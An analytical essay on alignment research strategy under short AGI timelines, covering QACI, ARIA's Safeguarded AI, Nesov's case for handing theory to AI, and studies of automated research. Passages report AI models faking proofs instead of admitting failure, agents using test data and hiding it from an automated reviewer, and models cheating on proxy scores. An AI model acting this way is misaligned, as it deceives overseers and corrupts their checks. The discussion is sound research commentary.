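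Even if AI succeeded completely in mathematics, that might not settle the dispute about AGI. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, an essay on the future of AI, treats whether language models can "solve math" as mostly independent of whether they can become generally intelligent. Proofs are unusually easy to check, so mathematics suits current training methods better than most research does. The mathematical results should still raise the estimate of someone who began with a 1% probability of AGI by 2030, because AI has done original work that many experts had expected to take much longer.

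### The case for funding slow work

Benson-Tilsen cares about forecasts mainly because they affect what people work on. But one of his arguments for slow projects doesn't require anyone to accept his timelines. Suppose the consensus is exactly right that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. Each funder ranks the projects and pays for the top few. Since the rankings are alike, all the money goes to projects that help within ten years. A project that would help in 30 years gets nothing, even if everyone agrees that it has some value.

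The mistake is to ignore what other funders have already done. Suppose everyone gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within ten years, and the first grant for slow work would do as much good if AGI comes late as the first grant for fast work would do if it comes early. The first grant should then go to fast work. As the best fast projects get funded, each further fast grant does less good. Once another fast grant would do less than three sevenths as much good as the first, the next grant should go to slow work.

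The neglect then sustains itself. Researchers don't propose slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders who see no good proposals have no reason to think they are missing anything.

The argument is sound if returns diminish and funders don't coordinate, but how much funding slow work should get still depends on the forecast. If the chance of AGI within ten years were 95%, the value of another fast grant would have to fall by about 95% before slow work became the better choice. The forecasts of late 2026 therefore weaken the case for slow work but don't eliminate it.

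Benson-Tilsen has another reason for favouring slow work. He believes that nobody will solve alignment within five years, and that everyone will therefore die if AGI arrives that soon. He advises people who can't help in that case to work on something that would help in 20 or 50 years. His advice depends on how much difference a person can make under each timeline, not only on how likely each one is, so someone who thinks that fast work could prevent a disaster has no reason to accept it.

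### Making people more intelligent

Neither argument favours agent foundations over other slow projects, and Benson-Tilsen now works on a different one, making people more intelligent. He chose it because alignment may be too hard for people as they are now to solve in time. The plan depends on how long the enhanced people have before AGI arrives. If they were ready to start in 2055 and AGI came in 2075, they would have 20 years. Benson-Tilsen considers getting them ready a year earlier almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year, because either would give them another year.

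(His 2023 post names another neglected project, which is to learn to understand AI developers so deeply that they would listen when told that their success would kill everyone.)

Benson-Tilsen argues for one way of enhancing people in *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* (2025). The project supports reprogenetics, the use of genetics and reproductive technology to let parents make choices about their future children's genomes. Parents could use it to lower their children's risk of many diseases, which is a reason to develop it whatever happens with AI. He also answers the objection that people want AGI to cure everyone already alive. He replies that greater human brainpower could bring the same benefits, and that although this might take longer, it wouldn't carry a large risk of killing everyone.

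The main difficulty with reprogenetics is that children take decades to become researchers, and more money can't speed that up. A child born in 2030 would be 25 in 2055. Benson-Tilsen forecasts that AGI will probably not have arrived by then, while the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will have surpassed human researchers in 2027. Reprogenetics therefore depends on long timelines, or a long halt, even more than agent foundations does, because theorists can publish partial results every year, but a new generation of researchers can't help with alignment until they grow up.

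Benson-Tilsen's career also shows that long timelines don't necessarily lead people to theory. In a 2026 discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, someone asked several researchers about the state of foundational work. In a reply that appears to be his, the writer says they have been "out of the game" for a couple of years. Benson-Tilsen expects there will be time for agent foundations, but he has worked on producing people who might be better at it.

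### Demski's continuing theoretical work

Demski expected much shorter timelines but kept working on theory. In the 2025 exchange, he was still developing mathematical ideas and trying to prove new theorems. He found language models modestly helpful, and their failures gave him a new problem to think about.

He blamed the bad proofs mainly on alignment. He thought models had a good understanding of what makes a step in a proof valid, but that their training rewarded them for giving people what they asked for. A model that couldn't find a proof therefore produced something that looked like one instead of admitting that it was stuck. Demski wrote that reasoning models had "a serious lying problem", and thought that training them in intellectual honesty might solve it. He had already taken up the subject of plausible but worthless AI output, which Wentworth calls "slop", in a February 2025 post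 called *Anti-Slop Interventions?*

If Demski is right, the same training would make AI more honest and better at research. That would help theorists, but also the people building AGI. Demski expected rapid progress partly because these failures might be fixed.

By late 2026 AI could produce correct proofs of very hard theorems, which solved part of the problem he described. The rest matters more in agent foundations than in most of mathematics. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only by-products. Few mathematicians would give proofs so little weight, but the description fits Demski's field well. In the five-and-ten problem, theorists have the proof but still lack a satisfactory definition of what it means for an agent to consider an action it will not take. A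 proof checker can't judge definitions, so theorists would have to rely on an AI's honesty and judgement, or on their own.

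## Orthogonal and Safeguarded AI: formal projects meant for a short deadline

Kosoy, Wentworth and Demski continued their theoretical work much as before. Two other projects also used mathematics but looked for approaches that required less of it, in case AGI came early. Orthogonal, a small non-profit, tried to write down a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue. Safeguarded AI, a British government programme, aims to let people use AI they don't fully trust by requiring a proof that its work is safe.

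### Orthogonal's bet

Tamsin Leake announced Orthogonal in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She expected significant progress on alignment within months to years.

Her plan, set out the next month in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, was to write a goal entirely in mathematics and to design an AI that would pursue any such goal. Leake wanted mathematics because a formula would keep its meaning, while an AI's concepts may change as it learns and improves itself. If people told an AI to protect "humans" as it understood the word, a later version might understand the word differently.

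To save time, Leake worked backwards from a story in which the world survives, studying only what the story required. She thought this let her skip confusing questions, such as what human values look like or what goals GPT-4 has. She also thought timelines were too short for governance to add more than a few years.

When people objected that nobody would finish a new kind of AI in time, she answered that the large AI companies might join in once a design existed, and that existing AI could help produce it. She conceded much of the point and expected the plan to fail in most possible futures, perhaps more than nine out of ten. But she saw no better option, and in Yudkowsky's terms the plan would still add dignity.

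### How QACI works

Orthogonal's candidate for the goal was QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). Nobody knows how to write human values as a formula, so the QACI formula refers to a person who could work them out.

Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a large block of random data, called the question, and shows it to the user. In Leake's example, the block is a gigabyte. The user then has a period of time, called the interval, to write an answer. The random data has no meaning and works like an address, because a gigabyte of it is extremely unlikely to occur twice by chance. Anything that locates the data therefore also locates the user.

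If the block had instead contained a request for a good way of scoring actions, padded to the same length, the user would have thought about it and written an answer. The AI has to choose an action that scores highly according to that answer. Since the answer was never written, the AI can only infer it from what it knows about the user and the world.

One interval is too short to work out what humanity should want, but the imagined answer can be a formula that contains another QACI question, along with the user's notes so far. A second imagined copy of the user reads the notes, makes some progress and passes on new notes, and the chain can be as long as necessary. This makes QACI attractive on a short deadline, because the serial work that worried Soares moves into a hypothetical past and takes no real time. The AI is left to estimate the result.

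Leake and Persson turned this story into mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. They start with all the universes a computer could simulate and give simpler ones more weight. In each universe they look for the question with a pair of programs. One program splits the state of the world into the block of data and everything else. The other puts the world back together with a different block. A pair counts for more if it is simple and fast, and if the altered world shares most of its past with the original.

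The calculation then searches the altered world's future for the answer. A genuine answer carries a signature that the AI would not have enough computing power to produce, which should prevent forgeries. Two more blocks of data, one recorded before the question and one after it, help identify the time and place. They might include the AI's code and large parts of the internet.

In the simplest version, the score of an action a is a weighted sum:

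S(a) = Σ over h of w(h) · s_h(a)

Here h is a hypothesis about which universe this is and where in it the blocks are, w(h) is its weight, and s_h(a) is the score that the answer found there gives to a. Leake and Persson also considered replacing the sum with a bargaining rule, so that no scoring function could gain influence by threatening others.

### Finding one person in a mathematical universe

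All of this fails if the calculation finds the wrong person or something that isn't a person. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake acknowledged that the extraction programs would return "garbage" in the vast majority of worlds, but she hoped the correct readings would stand out.

Under the formula, this could work if the wrong readings favour no action in particular. They would then roughly cancel out, and correct readings with only 10% of the weight could still decide the result. But if readings with another 20% of the weight all favoured some different action, they would outweigh the correct ones. Critics suggested this might happen if aliens faked the whole scene, or if someone in the imagined interval built a hostile AI that took control of the answer.

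Leake and Persson tried to guard against impostors by preferring the matching state of the world that is closest in time and by requiring the signature. They did not claim this was enough. The full calculation is also far too large for any computer, so nobody can run it to see whom it finds.

One reader wanted Orthogonal to try its methods on something easier first, such as an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. Someone replied on Orthogonal's behalf that diamonds are harder, because a definition of "diamond" has to remain valid however our understanding of physics changes, while a string of data stays the same. That is a good answer as far as locating the question is concerned, but QACI also has to specify what the user would have done if the question had been different. Theories of agency have no settled account of events that never happen, as the five-and-ten problem shows. When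 a reader raised this, Leake agreed that she still had things to work out.

The plan also lacked a method for building the AI. Leake and Persson simply assume one that tries to maximise whatever score the formula defines. A critic replied that nobody knew how to build such an AI, and that by the time anyone did, people would probably have better ideas about what to do with it.

It is unclear what became of Orthogonal. In March 2026 a donation page still carried the 2023 announcement in which Leake promised that when AI companies slowed down to gain time, Orthogonal would be doing the research that time was meant for. The organisation seems to have published no closing notice or recent progress report.

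### Proof against a world model

David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. According to *Safety-First Agents/Architectures Are a Promising Path*, he based it on a design by Eric Drexler, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. In a summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, a later proposal, people would use AI just short of AGI to build a detailed simulation of the world. They would then train an AI inside it and prove that this AI respects people's broad preferences and avoids catastrophe.

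Dalrymple developed the idea into Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The original design had three main parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the system that the AI will affect, such as an electricity grid. A safety specification defines acceptable behaviour, for instance by limiting how much a plan may raise the risk of a blackout compared with doing nothing. A gatekeeper checks the AI's proposals and accepts only those that come with a proof that they meet the specification in the model.

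The proof can be much easier to check than to find. Suppose an AI designs a controller for a grid and also supplies a function V, which assigns a number to every possible state x of the grid. The checker confirms four facts:

- V(x) is never negative.
- V(x) is at least 1 whenever there is a blackout.
- V is at most 0.001 at the start.
- From any state without a blackout, the average value of V one step later is no higher than V(x).

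The chance that a blackout ever happens is then at most 0.1%. If we stop the clock at the first blackout, the average value of V can never rise above 0.001, but a 1% chance of a blackout would alone contribute at least 0.01 to that average.

Nobody needs to know how the AI found V or have a theory of what an agent is. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, proposes training neural networks to find such functions while keeping the checker small enough to trust. AI's success with hard proofs in 2026 makes that part of the plan much more plausible.

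But the four facts are about the model, so the proof applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. If engineers had modelled the makeshift radio in Soares and Fallenstein's example without including radio waves, a valid proof about the model could still have been wrong about the real circuit.

Ammann's thesis contains several replies. The models should represent uncertainty without assigning it a probability, as Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypotheses do, so that a proof covers a range of possibilities. People would examine the assumptions with software that looks for counterexamples. While the system runs, a monitor would compare observations with the model, and a backup controller could take over. This is a sensible defence if problems show up in the measurements before they do serious damage. It offers less protection against a superintelligence that has found something its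 designers left out.

### ARIA changes course

The original plan set aside £18 million for machine learning. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) records that in June 2025 ARIA was looking for a single team to lead this work. The team would have developed specialised AI to use the programme's mathematical tools.

ARIA cancelled the selection before choosing anyone. Dalrymple attributed this to the speed of AI progress in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon acquire many of the abilities he had wanted the team to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to the tools and widened their scope from controlling physical systems to software, computer hardware and groups of AI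 agents.

Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. That would have reduced the danger only if developers kept high-risk AI off the open market, and ARIA wrote that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that they might do so. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

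This changed the purpose of the proofs. A gatekeeper was meant to protect the world from the AI behind it, whereas a verified firewall, Dalrymple's preferred demonstration, protects a power grid or water system from attackers using someone else's AI. He chose software partly because the programme had to have an effect sooner, with less time before AI transforms society, and software developers find out quickly whether something works.

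Wentworth had learned little from his hurried image editor, but ARIA picked a field with a better record. In an American defence programme called HACMS, software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs had always taken much more work as programs grew, and ARIA hopes AI will change that. Its latest call, which closed on 1 July 2026, offered money to teams that would build and verify critical components and to teams that would test those components by attacking them.

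The shift to software also weakens the objection about world models, because people wrote the rules that programs follow and can describe a firewall far more completely than an economy or a human being. A program proven correct can still fail because of a hardware fault or a mistaken specification.

### Dalrymple becomes more optimistic

By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped Dalrymple run the programme from the start, had replaced him as director, and he had become its technical adviser. His view of AI had also changed. In January, Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reported his warning that little time remained to prepare, and his forecast that AI would automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026. By May, AI had already gone further than this for some software. Ammann cites a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit unaided, a job estimated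 to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

Yet Dalrymple had come to think that things would probably turn out well. In a conversation published as *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considered unacceptable. Around 2012 he had not been worried about AI, because he expected very intelligent minds to converge on good values. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 showed him that a machine could become a brilliant strategist without acquiring any values. Recent language models mostly returned him to his earlier view, because he thinks they have learned from human writing what it means to be good, which he regards as a "natural abstraction", Wentworth's term.

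He had also lost hope in international governance, which he had strongly supported in 2023. He thought the spread of freely available models and China's progress in chipmaking had made it impossible to contain dangerous AI. In his view, letting AI improve itself further had become less risky than stopping.

Gabriel Alfour disagreed in *Dialogue*, a written debate with Dalrymple. Alfour thinks that neither people nor machines have found a single concept of goodness, and said that current models regularly deceive him. He also warned that anyone who talks to a language model for long enough will start to absorb its judgements. Dalrymple accepted that models often deceive users. He said that talking to them had restored his confidence, and that this ought to make some people suspicious. He had no benchmark that measured goodness well. His optimism therefore rests largely on personal impressions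 of systems that both men consider deceptive, which is weak evidence for such an important claim.

Safeguarded AI doesn't need him to be right. Dalrymple himself would not let current models run critical systems without formal verification.

### What each project gave up

Orthogonal saved time by leaving the question of human values to an imagined user and postponing the design of the AI. It kept its full ambition, but the plan still lacks a reliable way to find the user and an AI that will pursue a formula. Both may be as hard to develop as the problems Orthogonal avoided, and the project left little that anyone can use in the meantime. Orthogonal did change QACI to score actions instead of whole worlds, so that a weaker AI could at least offer advice, but this version still needs an AI built to follow the formula.

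Safeguarded AI gave up much more. It never tried to explain agency, and it requires safety limits for one system at a time instead of a complete account of what people value. It then dropped its own machine-learning research, its second round of physical applications and the hope of a worldwide gatekeeper. Its narrower goals mean it can deliver something useful before the whole theory exists, since a verified firewall helps whenever AGI arrives. But secure software doesn't give an AI good goals, so even complete success would leave the original problem of agent foundations unsolved.

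The programme still includes very ambitious theory. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for describing almost any system, and compares it to the 1970 relational model, the basis of most modern databases. The programme is due to finish in 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass human AI researchers. Ammann expects AI to do much of the work, and leaves open whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

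## Vladimir Nesov's case for leaving unfinished theory to AI researchers

Ammann is counting on AI to do much of the remaining work on Safeguarded AI. Such a transfer of unfinished research to AI is a handoff. Vladimir Nesov (2025) made a general case for planning research around handoffs in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a three-paragraph LessWrong post. He argued that people who expect AGI soon can reasonably work on theory they have no hope of finishing, because AI may finish it.

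### The argument

Nesov's reasoning has three premises:

1. AI will soon be able to advance alignment research, either by assisting people or by itself.
2. Somebody has to choose what that AI works on. Where people have no ideas to offer, they have to rely on the AI's judgement.
3. People can direct AI better along a line of research that they already partly understand.

Nesov concluded that partial progress is worth making now, even in fields where people alone would need decades to produce anything practical. He mainly had agent foundations and decision theory in mind. Interpretability could be useful before any handoff to AI researchers, as could AI control, which uses monitoring and other safeguards to get safe work out of an AI that might be hostile.

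Kosoy's case for slow theory depends on either long timelines or a halt, and Benson-Tilsen's argument about funding weakens as early AGI becomes more likely. Nesov's argument depends on neither a halt nor much chance of long timelines. It is also a reply to Soares's argument from serial time, if AI can do the serial steps much faster than people.

But that speed creates a problem for Nesov. If AI does theory 50 times as fast as people, five years of human progress would save it about five weeks, so saving labour can't be what makes the human work valuable. One reader compared theory with research on ageing, where people can usefully collect data until AI takes over. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI could quickly redo the theory, but nobody can speed up the collection of data on how people age over 30 years. People can contribute direction, since they may know which questions matter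 and why the obvious answers fail.

The argument also applies to almost any unfinished idea. When someone asked whether it extended to copying a human mind without scanning a brain, another reader replied that people still have to tell good ideas from bad ones. Nesov gives a reason to think unfinished theory keeps some of its value on short timelines, but his title claims more than that. Kabir Kumar, another reader, suggested a more accurate title that describes the value of long-horizon research as "prompting future AIs".

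### Who decides what the AI works on

In the highest-rated reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic argued that if the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their AI workers probably won't pursue it, and the earlier human effort will have been wasted. Theorists who want a handoff should therefore make their work credible and agree on how it would help. They should also build credentials and good relations with the companies, which may for a while need human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents.

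Jurkovic also advised postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap. *You should delay engineering heavy research* supports this with a calculation that a probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after a faster one launched in 2040. The same reasoning might persuade a theorist to wait for AI that proves theorems faster. But this reasoning applies only to work whose timing doesn't matter, and advice about where AI should start is useful only before the AI starts.

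Wentworth thought Jurkovic was wrong to worry about convincing the AI companies' leaders. He argued that no company had a lasting lead and that the best models did not stay private for long. As long as one leading company kept selling access, researchers outside the companies could direct nearly the best AI themselves, so he thought they should spend their time learning to use it well.

Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies control most of the computing power. Once AI could do their research, they would use more of that power themselves and outsiders would fall behind. Wentworth doubted that a lack of computing power would hold alignment research back. He also noted that at least five companies had plenty of computing power and that only one had to keep selling it. Teixeira's deeper worry was that faster alignment research wouldn't help if research towards dangerous AI sped up even more.

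Thane Ruthenis suggested several reasons why all the companies might stop selling their best models at about the same time. The models might become so useful for cyberwarfare that selling them would bring lawsuits and political pressure. Or they might become so good at running businesses that a company would earn more by starting its own. Companies could also restrict their best models to large, wealthy customers whose identity they had checked. Even a short delay in access would matter more if progress accelerated, and Ruthenis wrote that a 90-day lag could come to mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

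### Access at the end of 2026

Companies have so far kept selling access to their models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity ability. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is close to the ability that Ruthenis expected to end public access. OpenAI still released the model on 3 September 2026, with stronger safeguards. Willison noted that a limited group of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers due to follow within days.

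Anthropic restricted access differently. On 9 November it released one underlying model in two versions, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. This is a milder form of the restriction Ruthenis predicted. It should hardly affect people working on decision theory, because they can use the same underlying model through Fable.

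If every company stopped selling access to its models, outsiders would still have open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best of these and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each one's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer delay in cybersecurity. These figures leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so outsiders could be further behind a company's own researchers.

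Ruthenis's 90 days is almost exactly the lag that Raschka measured, but the difference in ability is much smaller than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so over that lag it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long. Outsiders could then have models only a few months old and still be unable to do the work that mattered.

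So Wentworth has been right about access up to now, while Teixeira and Ruthenis were mostly describing a faster period that may still come. Cost is not yet a serious barrier to theory either, judging by how cheaply Astra solved mathematical problems that had long been open. But Wentworth's reply answers only half of Jurkovic's objection. Outsiders can use AI to develop a theory of agents, but whoever builds AGI still has to apply it, so the theorists will need to convince a company or a government to do so.

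### A tenfold discount

Charbel-Raphaël, another reader of Nesov's post, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better than nothing for a future AI researcher. But he thought short timelines made such work less useful "by probably a factor of 10". If AGI is months or a few years away, deep theory takes time away from making existing systems safer or working on policy. Mistaken theory could also lead AI researchers to adopt bad ideas. He thought it might be better to give them less but better guidance, perhaps about research methods or how to verify results.

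He gave no calculation for the factor of ten, and nobody replied to him in the thread. But his point about lost hours is sound, and Nesov doesn't answer it in his argument. Nesov explains why theory keeps some value, but to recommend theory over work on current systems, he would have to compare the two.

The objection's strength also depends on what counts as the deadline. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov, thought people were treating their most likely forecast as certain. An early form of AGI might arrive soon and superintelligence much later, and a method that aligned the early AGI might fail on superintelligence. Researchers could then have more time to develop theory than a forecast for AGI suggests.

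Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since researchers who have spent years on theory would welcome an argument that it still matters. This is a fair warning, but it applies equally to researchers whose careers depend on current systems, and it can't show that Nesov is wrong. Evidence about what AI does with research problems is more useful for judging his argument.

### The same model with and without a score

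Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research in two studies from the summer of 2026, with opposite results. The main difference was whether the model could measure its own progress.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had an AI model work on ten well-known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five copies of the model worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities. For each fault, they also hid one test from the AI to check that a method hadn't just improved the scores the AI could see.

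The best methods improved results on all ten hidden tests and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the tests that the AI could see, they closed from 26% (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. On deception, the AI closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison was uneven because the AI could revise its methods more than a hundred times, while the people could not revise theirs at all. But the ability to keep revising cheaply is also an advantage, and the AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

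*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on questions that had no score. These were the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. For each question, an AI agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, more money for experiments, and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would any other submission. They gave overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

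The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions close to those in the papers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways when the test was repeated on one of the papers.

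Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the marks were low enough that these biases probably didn't decide the result. The kind of failure also matters for a handoff. If an AI picks up a promising theory and drops it after one weak test, theorists would be worse off than if it had never tried, because people might conclude that the theory had failed.

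A high score does not guarantee that a model will succeed at research or professional work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Stronger models have since come out, but they still have trouble with ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

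### Does human direction help?

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing Nesov's third premise, that people can direct AI better along lines they partly understand. In some runs, they gave the AI a human researcher's idea as a starting point. The AI had to implement the idea faithfully and build on it, but could abandon it if something else worked better. These runs did no better than runs in which the AI chose its own direction.

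This counts against Nesov's case for problems of that kind. When an AI can try 150 methods and score each one, a good first guess from a person hardly matters. But the experiment only compared runs with and without a human suggestion. Every run began with a survey of published research, so the AI could draw on human knowledge either way. Agent foundations has a much smaller literature and no benchmark, so an AI working on it would have fewer ideas to borrow and no score to judge them by.

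Without a score, the AI has to judge research directions for itself. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a confident researcher rated one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

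Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose correctly about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. In November, Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models and published the results as *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two other new models scored close to chance. OpenAI's models were solving famous mathematical problems that same autumn, so a model can evidently be good at mathematics without having this kind of judgement.

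The human figure needs some care because, before the discussions and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The reader thought neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. That would be a bigger problem in agent foundations, where able people disagree about whether whole agendas are worth pursuing.

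AI does much better at research once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and let them plan a series of experiments, which a separate AI carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

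These findings support Nesov's claim that AI needs human direction, but they also make a successful handoff less likely soon. Much of the work in agent foundations consists of choosing and reformulating questions, and an AI that does this badly won't make much progress on an unfinished theory. The handoff requires AI that can develop a theory but still benefits from human guidance. If AI goes from very bad to very good at this work within a few months, human guidance will be useful only briefly.

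Nesov argues that even if AI's judgement became superb, people would still have to know that it was superb and that the AI was using it on their behalf. If they had no ideas of their own, they would have to accept all of the AI's choices, but understanding part of a theory would let them check at least some.

### Proofs and definitions

Most of these studies look at experimental research. Theory is different because software can check its proofs. The mathematical results of 2026 leave little doubt that AI can produce such proofs, but it is still unclear whether AI can also find the right definitions.

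Work on natural latents shows the difference between checking a theorem and choosing a definition. The redundancy condition for natural latents is too strict for everyday concepts such as a dog, and the obvious looser version failed on counterexamples. If a theorist writes down a new version and asks an AI whether the translation theorem still holds, the AI can return a proof or a counterexample, which the theorist can trust after checking it. But if the theorist asks for the right condition, the AI could return 50 candidates, each with correct theorems, and checking the proofs would not show which candidate describes how minds form concepts. This is one reason Wentworth thinks people's own understanding limits how much research they can hand over to AI.

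The example also shows that unfinished theory can help an AI, because the failed definition and its counterexamples rule out candidate definitions it might otherwise try first and show what a better one has to do. *A Test Suite for Concepts* lists cases, from an enclosed gas to consciousness, that would make the task clearer still. An AI could check each candidate against every case, which would give it something like the score that Kirgis's agents lacked.

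A list of cases can also mislead, because an AI might find a definition that fits every listed case and little else. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes the same problem in experiments at Arcadia Impact. When researchers there told models to raise a score that stood in for an alignment question, the models often misunderstood the task's purpose and sometimes cheated openly. Theorists would need to keep some cases secret from the AI, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden tests.

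AI may eventually become good at finding definitions as well. In the discussion under Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one participant argued that training on proofs and experimental results won't make AI good at conceptual work except by luck, but expected companies to work on this weakness because ordinary science also needs new concepts and customers will pay for AI that can supply them. If so, commercial demand would lead AI companies to develop the skill the handoff requires, even if they don't care about agent foundations, and theorists could then use it.

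### Whether people could trust the results

Several readers of Nesov's post objected that he took the AI's cooperation for granted. Kajus wrote that the whole idea depends on whether people can trust that the future AI really wants to help. Kumar accused Nesov of assuming that an AI able to do years of alignment research would have few goals of its own. Another reader, TAG, answered that the assumption was no fallacy because the AI of the time had few goals. That reply is weaker now that companies sell AI as agents that work towards a goal for hours.

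A reader named Haiku went further and called the argument "just cope". Haiku thought the AI that people wanted as an assistant was already misaligned and becoming harder to correct as it grew more powerful. Haiku also thought safety research was far behind capabilities research and would not catch up even from an equal start. Haiku considered governance necessary and sufficient to prevent disaster, and much more achievable than technical alignment.

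Nesov's argument can withstand much of this because it compares AI doing alignment research with and without a partly developed theory to start from. Anthropic is already experimenting with such research. If companies go ahead with it, the results will probably be better where people have worked out part of the theory, even if they can't fully trust the AI. But the comparison doesn't address Haiku's claim about governance. Someone who thinks a halt is achievable and AI-led alignment research would probably fail has good reason to work on the halt.

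*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. The main reason is that the AIs doing the research make the same mistakes, since copies of a model share training and data. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they share a blind spot, all three could miss it 20% of the time, and someone who took their approvals as independent evidence would be far too confident.

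This danger is greatest where people can't easily check the work, as with definitions. A group of AI agents might all accept an elegant but mistaken account of what an agent is and then prove hundreds of correct theorems about it. Kirgis and colleagues found some grounds for hope, because the AI reviewer never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds of revision and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. In that case AI could recognise weak research but not repair it.

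Deliberate cheating was uncommon in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where monitoring caught it in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents used data from the tests and hid this from the automated reviewer. That rate might be tolerable when a hidden test can expose the cheating, but theorists would have no such test for most definitions. The newest models may not behave any better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, but said it had extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

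### What to leave for an AI successor

One reader of Nesov's post thought that if the goal is to hand unfinished theory to AI, theorists should concentrate on ways to verify an approach and on finding out whether it can work at all. Proving further theorems within an agenda would matter less, the reader thought, because AI would soon do that with fewer resources.

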